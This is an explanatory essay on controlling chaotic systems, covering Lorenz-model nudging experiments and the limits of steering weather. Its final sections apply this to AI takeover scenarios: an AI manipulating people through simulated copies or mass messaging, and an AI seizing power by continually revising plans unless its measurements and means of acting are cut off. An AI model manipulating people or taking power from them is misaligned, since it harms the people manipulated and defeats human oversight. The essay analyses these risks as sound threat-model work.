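Chaos can be an advantage under the right conditions. By making small changes, the operator of a chaotic system can choose among many cycles and switch between them, whereas a small change to a system with a regular cycle alters that cycle only slightly. Physicists did this with a real chaotic system in 1990. Random disturbances can still knock the system off its cycle, and the operator then has to wait for another chance to restore it.

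### From the Lorenz system to the weather

Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz’s butterfly attractor*, tried to keep the 1963 Lorenz system in one lobe. One computer run represented nature, and the controller received only noisy measurements of it, about nine in each circuit of a lobe. After each measurement, the controller ran a three-member ensemble forecast. If any member crossed to the other lobe, it nudged the system until the next measurement, basing the nudge on the difference between a member that crossed and one that did not.

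Using forecasts four circuits long and nudges of 0.05, the controller kept the system in the chosen lobe for over 100 circuits in 39 of 40 trials. To predict the lobe that far ahead without steering, a forecaster would need to know the starting state to more than 30 digits. The controller's estimate of the state was typically wrong by about 0.32, several times the size of the nudges.

Random nudges failed, as did most attempts with forecasts shorter than two and a half circuits. The system takes about 2.3 circuits on average to change lobes, so shorter forecasts probably gave the warning too late. Larger nudges were not always better, and at a size of 0.5 only 21 of the 40 trials succeeded.

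Miyoshi and Sun emphasise that nudges of about 3 per cent of the typical measurement error can be enough to control the system. But a nudge of 0.05 is about 9 per cent of the distance the controlled system moves in one step, and the controller may apply it at nearly every step. If the atmosphere needed pushes in that proportion, engineers could not come close to supplying them.

Later researchers have extended the method, so far in simple models. Sun, Miyoshi and Richard (2023), in *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model*, used small nudges to avoid extreme events in a larger toy atmosphere, although the controller could observe only part of it. In *Partial control of chaos* (2018), nudges of at most 0.055 kept a Lorenz system away from an unwanted outcome despite random disturbances of up to 0.080. The nudges can be smaller than the disturbances because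 the operator only has to return the system to a safe state, not fully undo each disturbance. In *Dynamics tuning with reservoir computer control* (2026), a machine-learned controller kept an eight-variable system close to its original attractor when the researchers changed the force driving it.

Steering real weather is much harder. People are far from being able to deflect hurricanes or prevent heatwaves, according to ThatsMaths' *Can We Control the Weather?* (2022). Cloud seeding, the main existing technique, works only in air that is already supersaturated with water vapour. A controller would also need a model that correctly predicts the effects of small pushes, and AI weather models in which tiny differences grow too slowly are weak at this. AI Impacts notes that the controller would have to adjust the inputs daily. Miyoshi and Sun add that a change that helps one place may harm another,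 so any real attempt would need legal and social agreement.

### What follows for highly capable AI

Chaos is a strong argument against stories in which an AI plans a long chain of exact events and then does not intervene. AI Impacts describes one in which an AI's remark slightly changes someone's tone of voice, and the consequences eventually lead to factories that kill everyone. No intelligence could reliably plan this in advance, or predict whether it will rain in Boston on a particular day next year.

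Chaos may also limit what an AI could learn by simulating a particular person. AI Impacts reports that errors in chaotic networks of neurons typically grow 2.7-fold in less than a second. If such errors affect what people say and do, which is uncertain, even an excellent copy would soon respond differently from the original. An AI could not then rehearse a long conversation with the copy and expect the person to give the same replies.

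Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the brain would make people harder to manipulate. It would make it harder to control one person over a long period by following a script, but a persuader in a conversation can adjust to each reply. Someone who writes to a million people needs to know only what share of them will respond. AI Impacts proposes studying the most effective brainwashing that people have achieved, which would be better evidence about the limits of manipulation than the behaviour of neurons.

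The argument gives even less reason to think that general AI will be hard to build. Heninger and Johnson point out that chaos could mean a brain has to be simulated in far finer detail, perhaps down to its atoms. But developers don't have to copy a brain to build a capable AI, and today's leading systems were not made that way. A machine can also reason well without reproducing a particular person's next thought.

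Chaos does not rule out AI greatly surpassing people in science, engineering or strategy, or taking power from them. An AI that revises its plan as events unfold needs to forecast only as far as the next revision. But it also needs continued access to measurements and some means of acting. If people cut off either, the AI would lose control of a chaotic system after a few error-doubling times, though it would keep whatever it had already gained.
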